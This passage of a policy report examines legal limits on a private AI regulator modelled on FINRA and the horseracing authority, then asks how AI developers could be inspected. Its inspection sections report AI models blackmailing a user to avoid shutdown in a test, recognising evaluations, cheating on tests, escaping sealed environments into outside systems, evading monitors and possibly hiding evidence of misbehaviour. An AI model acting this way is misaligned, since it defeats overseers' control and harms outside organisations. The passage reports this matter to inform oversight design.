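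As a stopgap, Thomas proposes that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the same law in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But such an agreement binds only the companies that sign it.

Thomas's other stopgap, limiting federal purchases to companies that follow approved standards, would put more pressure on a laboratory with large government contracts than on one that sells mainly to consumers. It also has legal limits. In 2022, at least two federal appeals courts blocked the president from using procurement law to require vaccination for contractors' employees. A condition on how a developer tested the model it is selling is much closer to ordinary purchasing, so it would have a better chance in court. Compulsory membership and fines for companies that never agreed to the rules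 would still need a statute.

### From coal prices to phone bills

The private nondelegation doctrine limits what that statute could contain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine's outlines to two cases about coal. A federal law of the 1930s required smaller coal producers to follow the minimum wages and maximum hours that their largest competitors negotiated with mine workers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

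Congress then passed a revised law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

The Court applied the same test in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for people who would otherwise struggle to get it. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenues, and the FCC uses these figures to set the payments. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. The Court answered that the figures couldn't take effect without the FCC's approval, and that this approval was enough "regardless of how freely given".

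That answer helps an AI body that has to update its tests quickly. The Cato Institute essay argues that requiring government approval to make private power constitutional defeats the purpose of self-regulation, because each added approval brings back the delays that a private body was supposed to avoid. But if approval counts even when the agency gives it readily, the agency could approve a routine change to a test within days. The doctrine therefore causes less delay than the essay suggests, but it also protects the public less, since an agency could satisfy it by approving rules that it barely understands. Courts might still expect closer review of an AI body, because the telephone nonprofit only did arithmetic and an AI body would decide which risks are acceptable.

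Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle", the courts' term for guidance on how to use its power. Courts have accepted very vague principles, including an instruction to set "fair and equitable" prices, but some justices are becoming less willing to accept such vagueness. In June 2026 Chief Justice Roberts called the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices "startlingly abstract", and Justice Gorsuch went further. A law that told an agency only to make AI safe would invite a legal challenge. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets thresholds for deaths and property damage, is a legally safer model.

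### Alpine: a penalty that can't wait for an appeal

Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, went to court after FINRA accused it of violating an earlier disciplinary order and tried to expel it through an expedited process, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that expelling Alpine before that review probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine. An expelled broker has to close, so a victory at the SEC might come too late to save the company.

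The ruling was narrow and preliminary. It let FINRA's hearing go ahead as long as any expulsion waited for SEC review. The court didn't decide whether FINRA could impose lesser penalties before that review or whether its hearing officers had to be appointed by the government. One of the three judges would have stopped the whole proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

For an AI developer, an order to withdraw its main model could be as damaging as expulsion. Under the reasoning in *Alpine*, a private body probably couldn't impose such an order and leave the company to appeal afterward.

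### The horseracing cases

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 is the closest precedent for a new SRO, because Congress copied much of it from the securities laws. It authorizes a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write rules on doping and racetrack safety and to punish violations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the Authority.

Congress at first gave the FTC less power over the Authority than the SEC has over FINRA. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the act, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the act down in 2022 for this reason. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, much as the SEC can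 do with FINRA's. Every appeals court that has since ruled on the amended rulemaking provisions has upheld them.

The courts still disagree about the Authority's enforcement powers. It can search stables, demand records, impose fines and ask a federal court for an injunction. The FTC can review a fine from scratch, but the fine takes effect at once unless the FTC or its judge suspends it. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit struck down these powers, though the Supreme Court temporarily blocked that ruling, according to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*. On 30 June 2025 the justices sent the case back for reconsideration in light of the telephone decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, Inc. v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective*. They also sent back two cases in which lower courts had upheld the powers.

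The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025 in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. It reasoned that the FTC could overturn any penalty and could use its new power over the rules to restrict searches or make the Authority ask permission before each case. Because the challengers had attacked the law as a whole, they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. The federal government agrees with the court. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jockey whom the Authority punishes for whipping a horse too often. The FTC could watch the same video and decide for itself, which would make the Authority's decision little more than a recommendation.

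On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit disagreed for the third time. Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote that FTC review at the end of an enforcement case comes too late. He described a woman who said in her appeal that three of the Authority's investigators came to her home, questioned her, and searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years. She later settled, so the FTC never ruled on whether any of this was justified. Duncan also rejected the Sixth Circuit's suggestion that the FTC could require the Authority to get its permission in advance, because Congress had given the enforcement powers to the Authority and an agency can't rewrite a statute.

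The government's video example shows that some penalties can work as recommendations, which may be enough to defeat a challenge to the whole law. But the Fifth Circuit better describes what being investigated is like. AI developers would have similar complaints because, whatever happens to the fine, an examiner has already used most of the power that matters by reading a laboratory's confidential research.

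The Fifth Circuit distinguished FINRA from the Authority. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take them to court, and revoke FINRA's powers or remove its board members. The FTC cannot investigate or sue in the Authority's place, nor can it revoke the Authority's powers or remove its board members. But the court expressed no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional, and it noted that the older decisions upholding FINRA had not considered a challenge to a private body's use of executive power.

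| Body | Can the agency change its rules? | Do penalties wait for agency review? | Can the agency enforce the rules itself? | Who can remove board members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Yes | Fines and suspensions usually do; bars usually don't | Yes | The SEC, for cause |
| Horseracing Authority | Yes, since 2022 | Only if the FTC or its judge suspends them | No, according to the Fifth Circuit | Only the board |
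| Thomas's AI body | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Only the board |

In August the government asked the Supreme Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case. The petitions were still pending on 8 September, according to the Congressional Research Service. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* noted in June that the Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again, and that an injunction still blocked the Authority's enforcement in Louisiana. If an AI law split the courts in the same way, a laboratory in San Francisco might have to obey a body that a competitor in Texas could ignore.

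### Who may appoint and remove the board?

The Constitution also controls who can hold federal power. Under the Appointments Clause, the president appoints officers of the United States with the Senate's consent, though Congress can let the president or a department head appoint lower-ranking officers without it. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA violates this clause and that an AI version would too. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law, but none of them was appointed in either of these ways. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets and has made the same argument in a broker's case against the SEC.

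Thomas published his July essay a week before Morgan's and did not address the Appointments Clause, but his design partly answers an objection based on it. The agency would approve every rule, hear appeals and be able to bring its own cases, so the private staff would never make the final decision. Morgan would probably reply that FINRA already works much like this. He objects to private people using government power at all, even under supervision.

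Courts have so far been more accepting of private bodies than Morgan is. They often apply a test from a 1995 case about Amtrak, under which a corporation counts as part of the government if Congress created it by statute to serve government purposes and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit found that the Horseracing Authority failed this test, so its directors didn't need constitutional appointments. The result is awkward because Morgan objects to the lack of government appointments, and that same lack exempts the Authority from the Appointments Clause. A 2024 petition listed on SCOTUSblog asked the Supreme Court to settle the question, but the Court hasn't done so.

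If Morgan's view prevailed, Congress could use the PCAOB as a model instead. Everyone in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) accepted that the audit regulator was part of the government, despite its nonprofit form. Only the SEC could remove its board members, and only for good cause. The Court assumed that the president also needed good cause to remove SEC commissioners, and decided that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection but let the PCAOB continue.

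In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court also struck down laws protecting the heads of independent executive agencies from removal. *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality of Executive Agencies* (Somin, 2026) suggests that the agencies' existence might now be open to challenge, because Congress wanted them to be independent and might not have created them otherwise. A new AI law could avoid this problem by making the supervisor removable from the start.

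Because of *Slaughter*, Thomas relies on the SRO's private board for independence, not on the agency that supervises it. He would give board members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and each member would need the support of both groups. The agency could veto a new member but couldn't dismiss a sitting one.

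This would make it harder for a president to replace the board, but the agency would still approve the budget, and the SEC's cuts to PCAOB salaries show how much pressure that power allows. The plan also has a legal drawback that Thomas doesn't discuss. The Fifth Circuit counted the board's exclusive power to remove its directors against the Horseracing Authority. In the telephone case, the Supreme Court counted the FCC's power to appoint the nonprofit's board in the arrangement's favor.

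A compromise would let the supervising agency remove governors for proven misconduct or neglect, as the SEC can at FINRA, but not for disagreeing with the president. The agency should not choose most of the governors, because that could make the body part of the government. The governors would then have to be appointed the way the Constitution requires for federal officers, and the president could probably demand the power to dismiss them.

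### Rivals as judges, and the right to a jury

*Carter Coal* also rested on due process, because the coal producers were regulating their own competitors. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim against the Horseracing Authority, whose board has five members from outside the industry and four from within it. The independent majority on Thomas's proposed board would help an AI body in the same way. But the board would also hear appeals, so an executive from one laboratory could vote on whether a rival's model stays off the market. Congress could avoid this by letting only the independent governors decide individual cases. Agency approval is especially important for rules that bind foreign developers, who would have no vote on them.

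Fines raise a separate problem. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had fined a hedge fund manager through its own hearings. The Supreme Court held that a person the SEC accuses of fraud has a right to a jury trial before paying a civil penalty. The Court reasoned that imposing fines meant to punish is traditionally the courts' job, and that securities fraud closely resembles the kind of fraud people have long been able to sue over.

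*Jarkesy* leaves room for some penalties without a jury. The Court left in place a 1977 decision that allowed OSHA fines for breaking workplace safety rules, because Congress had created new duties unlike anything in traditional law. A fine for skipping a required biological test might also be allowed without a jury. A fine for failing to take reasonable care would be riskier, since it resembles an ordinary negligence claim.

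It is also unclear how far the right to a jury applies when a private body imposes the penalty. The Constitution mostly restrains the government, and courts have generally treated FINRA as private. Morgan complains that brokers therefore lack the full protection of the Bill of Rights. Minsky (2026) reported in October that a Florida horse trainer had sued over sanctions for alleged doping, arguing that he should have had a jury (*Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions*).

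State regulators have more freedom for now, because the federal right to a jury in civil cases doesn't bind the states. But an oil and gas company has asked the Supreme Court to apply *Jarkesy*'s limits to state proceedings (Corso, 2026, *Justices Asked To Curtail State Actions Under Jarkesy*). If the company wins, the ruling would also affect any fines sought by California's proposed AI monitors.

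Thomas would leave large fines to the supervising agency. This resolves the objection to private power but not the one in *Jarkesy*, which concerned an agency's own hearings. The agency should have to sue for large fines in federal court, where the developer can ask for a jury.

### Is a model speech?

A developer might also argue that releasing a model is speech, and that requiring approval first is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to punishment afterward. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

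The free-speech objection is strongest for open-weight models, since putting a file online for anyone to download looks a lot like publishing. The government would answer that the rules concern what a model can do. Few people read a model's parameters to learn its developer's opinions, and a test of whether the model can help someone make a virus doesn't depend on its politics. This answer would be much weaker if the body also tested models for misinformation or political bias. An AI law is therefore safer from legal challenge if the body can consider only a short list of physical and security dangers when deciding whether to approve a model.

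If a court did treat approval as a restraint on speech, the approval procedure would matter too. In 1965 the Supreme Court considered a Maryland law that made cinemas submit films to a censorship board. The Court required the board to decide quickly, go to court promptly if it wanted to ban a film, and prove that the ban was justified. An AI law could require the same of the supervising agency with little loss of safety, provided the agency could hold back a dangerous model while the court considered the case.

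### Drafting a law that would survive

Congress can't know how the Supreme Court will resolve the horseracing dispute, so it would be sensible to satisfy the stricter court now. No rule should take effect without the supervising agency's approval, and the agency should be free to amend any rule. If it could reject only unlawful proposals, Congress would be repeating the mistake it made with horse racing. Thomas worries that a politicized agency would abuse the power to amend, so he would limit its amendments to the private body's assigned subjects and require it to give reasons that a court can review. Those limits look constitutionally safe because the agency would still choose the policy.

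Penalties should wait until the agency has reviewed the facts for itself, unless the developer accepts the penalty. Because a harmful model could stay in use during the review, the private body could recommend an emergency restriction, which the agency would issue in its own name and defend at a prompt hearing. The FRONTIER Act already gives the Secretary of Commerce a power of this kind. Cato would also require an agency to make any decision that compels disclosure or suspends a model, or to review it before it takes effect.

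The agency also needs its own power to investigate and sue, which Thomas includes partly because he thinks exclusive private enforcement would be unconstitutional. It should also be able to stop an investigation by the private body, because Duncan objected that the FTC couldn't overrule the Authority's decisions to investigate or charge someone. Requiring agency approval for searches and demands for confidential records would go further. It would slow some examinations, but a standing approval for routine checks could cover most of them. All of this belongs in the statute, since the Fifth Circuit wouldn't let an agency add it later.

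Cato's more radical suggestion is to divide the work among several private evaluators. One for cyber risks would answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks would answer to the health department. Evaluators that only test and advise would raise far fewer constitutional questions than a single body that also investigates and punishes. The drawback is that a developer would deal with several agencies, some of which might be slow to act on an evaluator's warning.

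Whichever design Congress picks, it should plan for a court striking down part of the law. The Fifth Circuit struck down the horseracing law's enforcement powers but left its rules in place, and under that court's reading of the law, the FTC has no general power to enforce most of those rules. An AI law could provide that if a court takes away the private body's enforcement powers, the supervising agency takes over that body's open cases and funding the same day.

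## Can AI developers be inspected as other industries are?

Inspectors can already find weaknesses in how an AI developer works, but they can't yet certify that a model is safe in the way UL certifies a heater. New legal powers wouldn't fix this on their own, because a right to examine any model helps only if the examiner knows what to test for and can trust the result.

### Five conditions

The industries in the earlier sections suggest five conditions that make an inspection informative. The product or organization has to stay the same long enough for the result to still apply. People have to agree on the hazards. Two competent inspectors should get the same result. Failures should become known and reveal which tests were inadequate. The inspectors also need to understand the work about as well as the people who do it.

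Frontier AI doesn't fully meet any of the five conditions. Heaters meet all five. Hospitals meet only some, which may be why accreditors and government inspectors so often disagree about the same hospital.

| Condition | Electric heaters | Hospitals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable object | Yes, unless the maker changes a part | No; staff and patients change daily | A saved copy of a model is stable, but the service built on it is not |
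| Agreed hazards | Fire, burns and electric shock | Mostly | For a few kinds of misuse; much less for loss of control |
| Repeatable tests | Yes | Partly | Partly; results depend on settings, tools and the tester's judgment |
| Feedback from failures | Frequent and easy to trace | Frequent but hard to trace | No catastrophe so far; developers hold most records of lesser incidents |
| Skilled inspectors | Yes | Usually | A few; most experts work for developers |

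### Model, release or company?

A law that requires a certificate has to specify what the certificate covers. The Business Software Alliance complained that California was creating a class of AI auditors before its legislature had decided what an audit should evaluate. An audit could evaluate at least three things.

A certificate for a model would resemble a UL listing, since a saved copy of the model doesn't change. But customers never use the model on its own, and the developer's settings affect what it can do. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the limit of what the model could do. Both choices are sensible, but the safety results may not hold for a customer who uses the highest setting.

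A certificate for a release would cover the model together with its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and the tools it can use. This is closer to what the public encounters, and it resembles the hoverboard standard, which required testing the battery and drive train together. But an assessor would have to test the model as people will use it, which is difficult. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledged that many earlier evaluations had treated models like chatbots. An assessor can learn little from such tests about an agent that writes and runs its own code for hours.

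A certificate for a company would resemble hospital accreditation or an INPO evaluation. The assessor would examine how the developer decides what to test, who can stop a release and how staff respond to warnings. The certificate would remain valid when the developer changed models, but it would not guarantee good conduct, since Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a similar one.

### Why certificates go out of date

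The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that certifying a system at one point in time fails if the system changes between measurements. A developer may retrain a model, loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool within weeks of approval. Retesting everything after each change would overwhelm the assessors, so the certificate should list the changes that void it, much as UL's written description lists the parts a manufacturer can't replace. For smaller defects, the Cato Institute essay suggests provisional certification with a deadline for fixing them.

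Customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on their own examples. This is the hardest problem for open-weight models. OpenAI has warned that determined attackers could fine-tune its open models to remove their refusals, and that it could not add protections or withdraw access afterward. An assessor of an open-weight model has to test the most dangerous version that a skilled attacker could make, because the approved version may not be the one that does harm.

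Tools cause a similar problem, since the customer often chooses them and the developer can't foresee every combination. The certificate can list the tools the assessor tried, so that a business adding others knows it is relying on its own judgment.

### Agreeing on the hazards

Most proposals for testing models focus on whether they can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or escape their developers' control. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that the public won't trust an oversight body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Those concerns are legitimate, but no test before release can measure a model's effect on employment, and a broader mandate would be easier to attack as a restriction on speech.

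Loss of control is the least settled of the usual three hazards. Researchers test for "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in July 2025 that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and had no hypotheses or control conditions.

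In one well-known example, Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Most news coverage left out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. The researchers replied that extreme scenarios reveal what a model is capable of, even if they don't show what it will normally do. That is a good reason to run such tests when looking for unknown hazards, but a certifier also needs a pass mark and some evidence that models above it are safer than models below it.

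### Models that recognize tests

Some AI models can tell when they are being tested, unlike a heater in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that specializes in AI scheming. OpenAI and Apollo trained two models to read and reason about anti-scheming rules before acting, then counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in the other.

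The training may have made the models more honest, but OpenAI cautioned that they may also have become better at noticing when they were being evaluated. A model that behaved well only when it noticed would produce the same figures. Soon afterward, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown signs of suspecting a test in about 13 percent of automated scenarios, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, a Greek news article. The true share could be higher, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, an evaluator, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its later work with OpenAI has demonstrated that awareness of evaluation affects how models behave. Hospital staff also seem to behave differently when they know surveyors are watching.

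Tests of a model's ability can also mislead. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measured the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model. Two careful, honest assessors could therefore publish different results from the same tests.

Keeping tests secret solves part of this problem. It works well for tests of knowledge, such as whether a model can correct a mistake in a dangerous laboratory procedure. It works less well for tests of behavior, because a model may react to an artificial situation even if the question is new.

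Keeping tests secret also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't find the errors in a test they haven't read, and a developer that fails a secret test can't easily argue that it was unfair. The questions can also leak through hiring, as the PCAOB's inspection lists did, or through the developer's own servers if the assessor runs the tests there. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and all retired questions but keep current ones secret. A developer that failed could see the questions it failed on and appeal, and the assessor would then retire those questions.

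Anthropic concluded in 2025 that test scenarios should look more like normal use. Assessors could go further and compare a model's behavior in tests with a sample of its real work, after removing customers' personal details. If the model broke rules much more often in real work than in tests, the test results would deserve little trust.

### Harm before release

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release. That may be too late, since a developer can use a new model internally before then. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was an inadequate framework because models could be dangerous earlier. It later studied internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with non-public information from the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have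 started small "rogue deployments", in which agents operate outside the company's control. The agents couldn't yet have made such deployments hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

That summer, models did serious harm during testing. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, describes more than 17,000 actions over a weekend and says OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organizations' systems.

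Assessors can cause this kind of accident. To learn what a model can do in a cyberattack, they sometimes have to switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic blamed itself for relying on the test environment as the only barrier, and that a third party supplied the environment. A law that requires dangerous tests should also regulate how assessors run them. It should require at least several independent barriers and a person who watches the test and can stop it. Only assessors that can contain a model should be licensed to test it.

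The incidents also show that an assessor's duties should begin when a developer starts testing a model or using it internally, because the worst harm may occur before the company applies for permission to release it.

### What 20 clean releases prove

AI developers might answer that they have released many models without a catastrophe. But if each release had an independent 14 percent chance of causing one, a company could still make 20 releases safely about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean record of 20 releases therefore gives a 95 percent upper bound on the risk of about 14 percent per release.

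The 14 percent figure is an upper bound, and the actual risk could be close to zero. The record is too short to show whether the company is very safe or has been lucky. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take about 300 clean releases, and lowering it to 0.1 percent about 3,000.

The assumptions probably understate the developer's risk. New models can do more than old ones, so the next release may be riskier than the last 20. The releases also share safeguards and training methods, so a flaw nobody has exploited yet could be present in all of them. On the other hand, a count of releases leaves out how much people use each model. Millions of conversations without a particular harm are good evidence about ordinary dangers, such as bad medical advice, but much weaker evidence about a rare attack by an expert.

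Inspectors could learn more from lesser incidents. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim, but if the number is roughly right, researchers have enough cases to look for common causes, which they can't do with catastrophes that haven't happened. Comparing companies by their incident totals would be a mistake, because the company that looks hardest will find the most.

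### Evaluators inside the companies

To investigate incidents or judge a company's decisions, outsiders need to see more than the finished model, but until recently they saw little else. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's June results on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish them.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei and then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Unnamed people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over the evaluators' publications (carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve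 whole reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute those removals.

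The first results show how much depends on those categories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but the assessment notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. That is a fair concern, but the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's reasoning. A supervising agency could read the full version and say whether the evidence supported the conclusions, without publishing Anthropic's secrets.

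OpenAI announced four narrower pilots on 16 November. The table combines its terms with Anthropic's.

| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access; no veto on publication |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Limited access; needs approval to publish |
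| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | One run; the scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a research group | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks on site |
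| OpenAI | Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Problems that appear during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of OpenAI's evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without being approved by OpenAI in advance, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

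These investigations are useful, but they aren't what Altman promised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Checking this is the basic job of the annual auditor in the FRONTIER Act. The rule on conversations is also worrying, because an employee who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to say so with the company listening.

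Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to real inspection, though it is small. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the government examiners who work full time inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). INPO used to send about 20 people to a single nuclear site, where the technology was decades old. Six people can still investigate a few questions well, but their work shouldn't be mistaken for an inspection of the whole company.

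### Pay, computing power and secrets

The supply of inspectors depends partly on who pays them. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it free access to and use of their models, according to its *Featured Research* page. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so at least one evaluator can grow without charging the companies it examines. Other evaluators have closer ties to developers. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before hiring it. The prospect of such an acquisition could influence an evaluator far more than any inspection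 fee.

Evaluators also need computing power, since testing agents at full effort means running large models for a long time. OpenAI is supplying it to Apollo and Transluce. This is practical, but it lets the developer limit how many tests an evaluator runs and perhaps watch the tests in progress. Thomas's levy on companies that sell computing power could solve this if Congress let those companies pay part of it in computing time, which the supervising agency would give to evaluators.

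Testers may also need classified knowledge, and therefore a security clearance, to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that test findings could become national security assets, and that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

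Requiring inspectors to hold security clearances would shrink an already small pool of experts, because foreign citizens generally can't get them, and would limit what inspectors could tell the public. Keeping the classified work separate would be better. A small team at CAISI could run the tests that need clearances and give the assessor a result, while inspectors without clearances examined the company's procedures, monitoring and incident records.

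### Starting with the company

Overseers can examine how companies manage risk without waiting for reliable model tests, and METR has already learned a good deal this way. In May 2026, it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

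Assessors can learn even more by attacking a company's safeguards, such as the monitoring systems developers use to catch AI agents that misbehave inside the company. A METR researcher spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR researcher did the same at OpenAI that autumn with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, and also found new weaknesses. If an attack on a monitor works, the company can fix the flaw and another assessor can repeat the attack.

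The main objection to process inspection is its poor record when inspectors check only paperwork, as they did at Andersen and PIP. An AI assessor should therefore spend most of its time on controls with a clear pass-or-fail test.

Incident reporting could begin just as early, but it depends on accurate records. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their own misbehavior, and recommended treating the tools that record that evidence as critical to security. Agents should therefore be unable to alter logs of their own actions. The law should also punish a company more for hiding an incident than for having one, because otherwise developers will have a reason not to look for incidents.

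INPO's inspectors watch nuclear operators handle simulated emergencies. An assessor of AI developers could run a similar exercise by having a harmless agent try to leave its test environment at night, without warning the staff, and measuring how long they took to notice and shut it down.

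## Would a body of rival laboratories serve the public or its members?

A body run by rival AI laboratories would probably serve the public when its members disagree, and serve its members when they all want the same thing. They might all want longer deadlines, more secrecy about accidents and rules that newcomers struggle to afford. A good design has to protect the public even when no member has a reason to object.

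### A very small club

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists six members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so no single broker's vote matters much. In a body of six, each company would have a sixth of the votes and, if they shared the costs equally, provide a sixth of the budget.

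Expelling a member would be almost unthinkable, both because the government might rely on its models and because the economic damage could spread widely. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper on the danger of over-investment, puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion. Shutting a leading developer out of the market could hurt suppliers and investors far beyond AI, and they would complain to officials.

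A small membership could also write rules that hurt outsiders without mentioning them. If every new model needed $20 million of testing, a company that spends billions would hardly notice, but a startup might give up. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a model after release would ban open-weight models, because nobody can recall parameters already downloaded. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares this danger to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics.

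The comparison is useful but incomplete, because an open-weight model cannot be recalled, and that is a real reason to test it more carefully. A fair rule would set the same limit on dangerous abilities for every model. Some open-weight models, but not all, would meet it.

### Supporters and critics

The case for cooperation is that a laboratory slowing down alone loses ground to the others. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, but no laboratory did. OpenAI's Altman said in September 2026 that coordination would give companies "enough time to do this safely", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Google DeepMind's Hassabis wants the board to include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, which would partly answer the charge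 that the large companies want to write rules for everyone else. Anthropic's Amodei has rejected the idea that one must choose between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely, arguing that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

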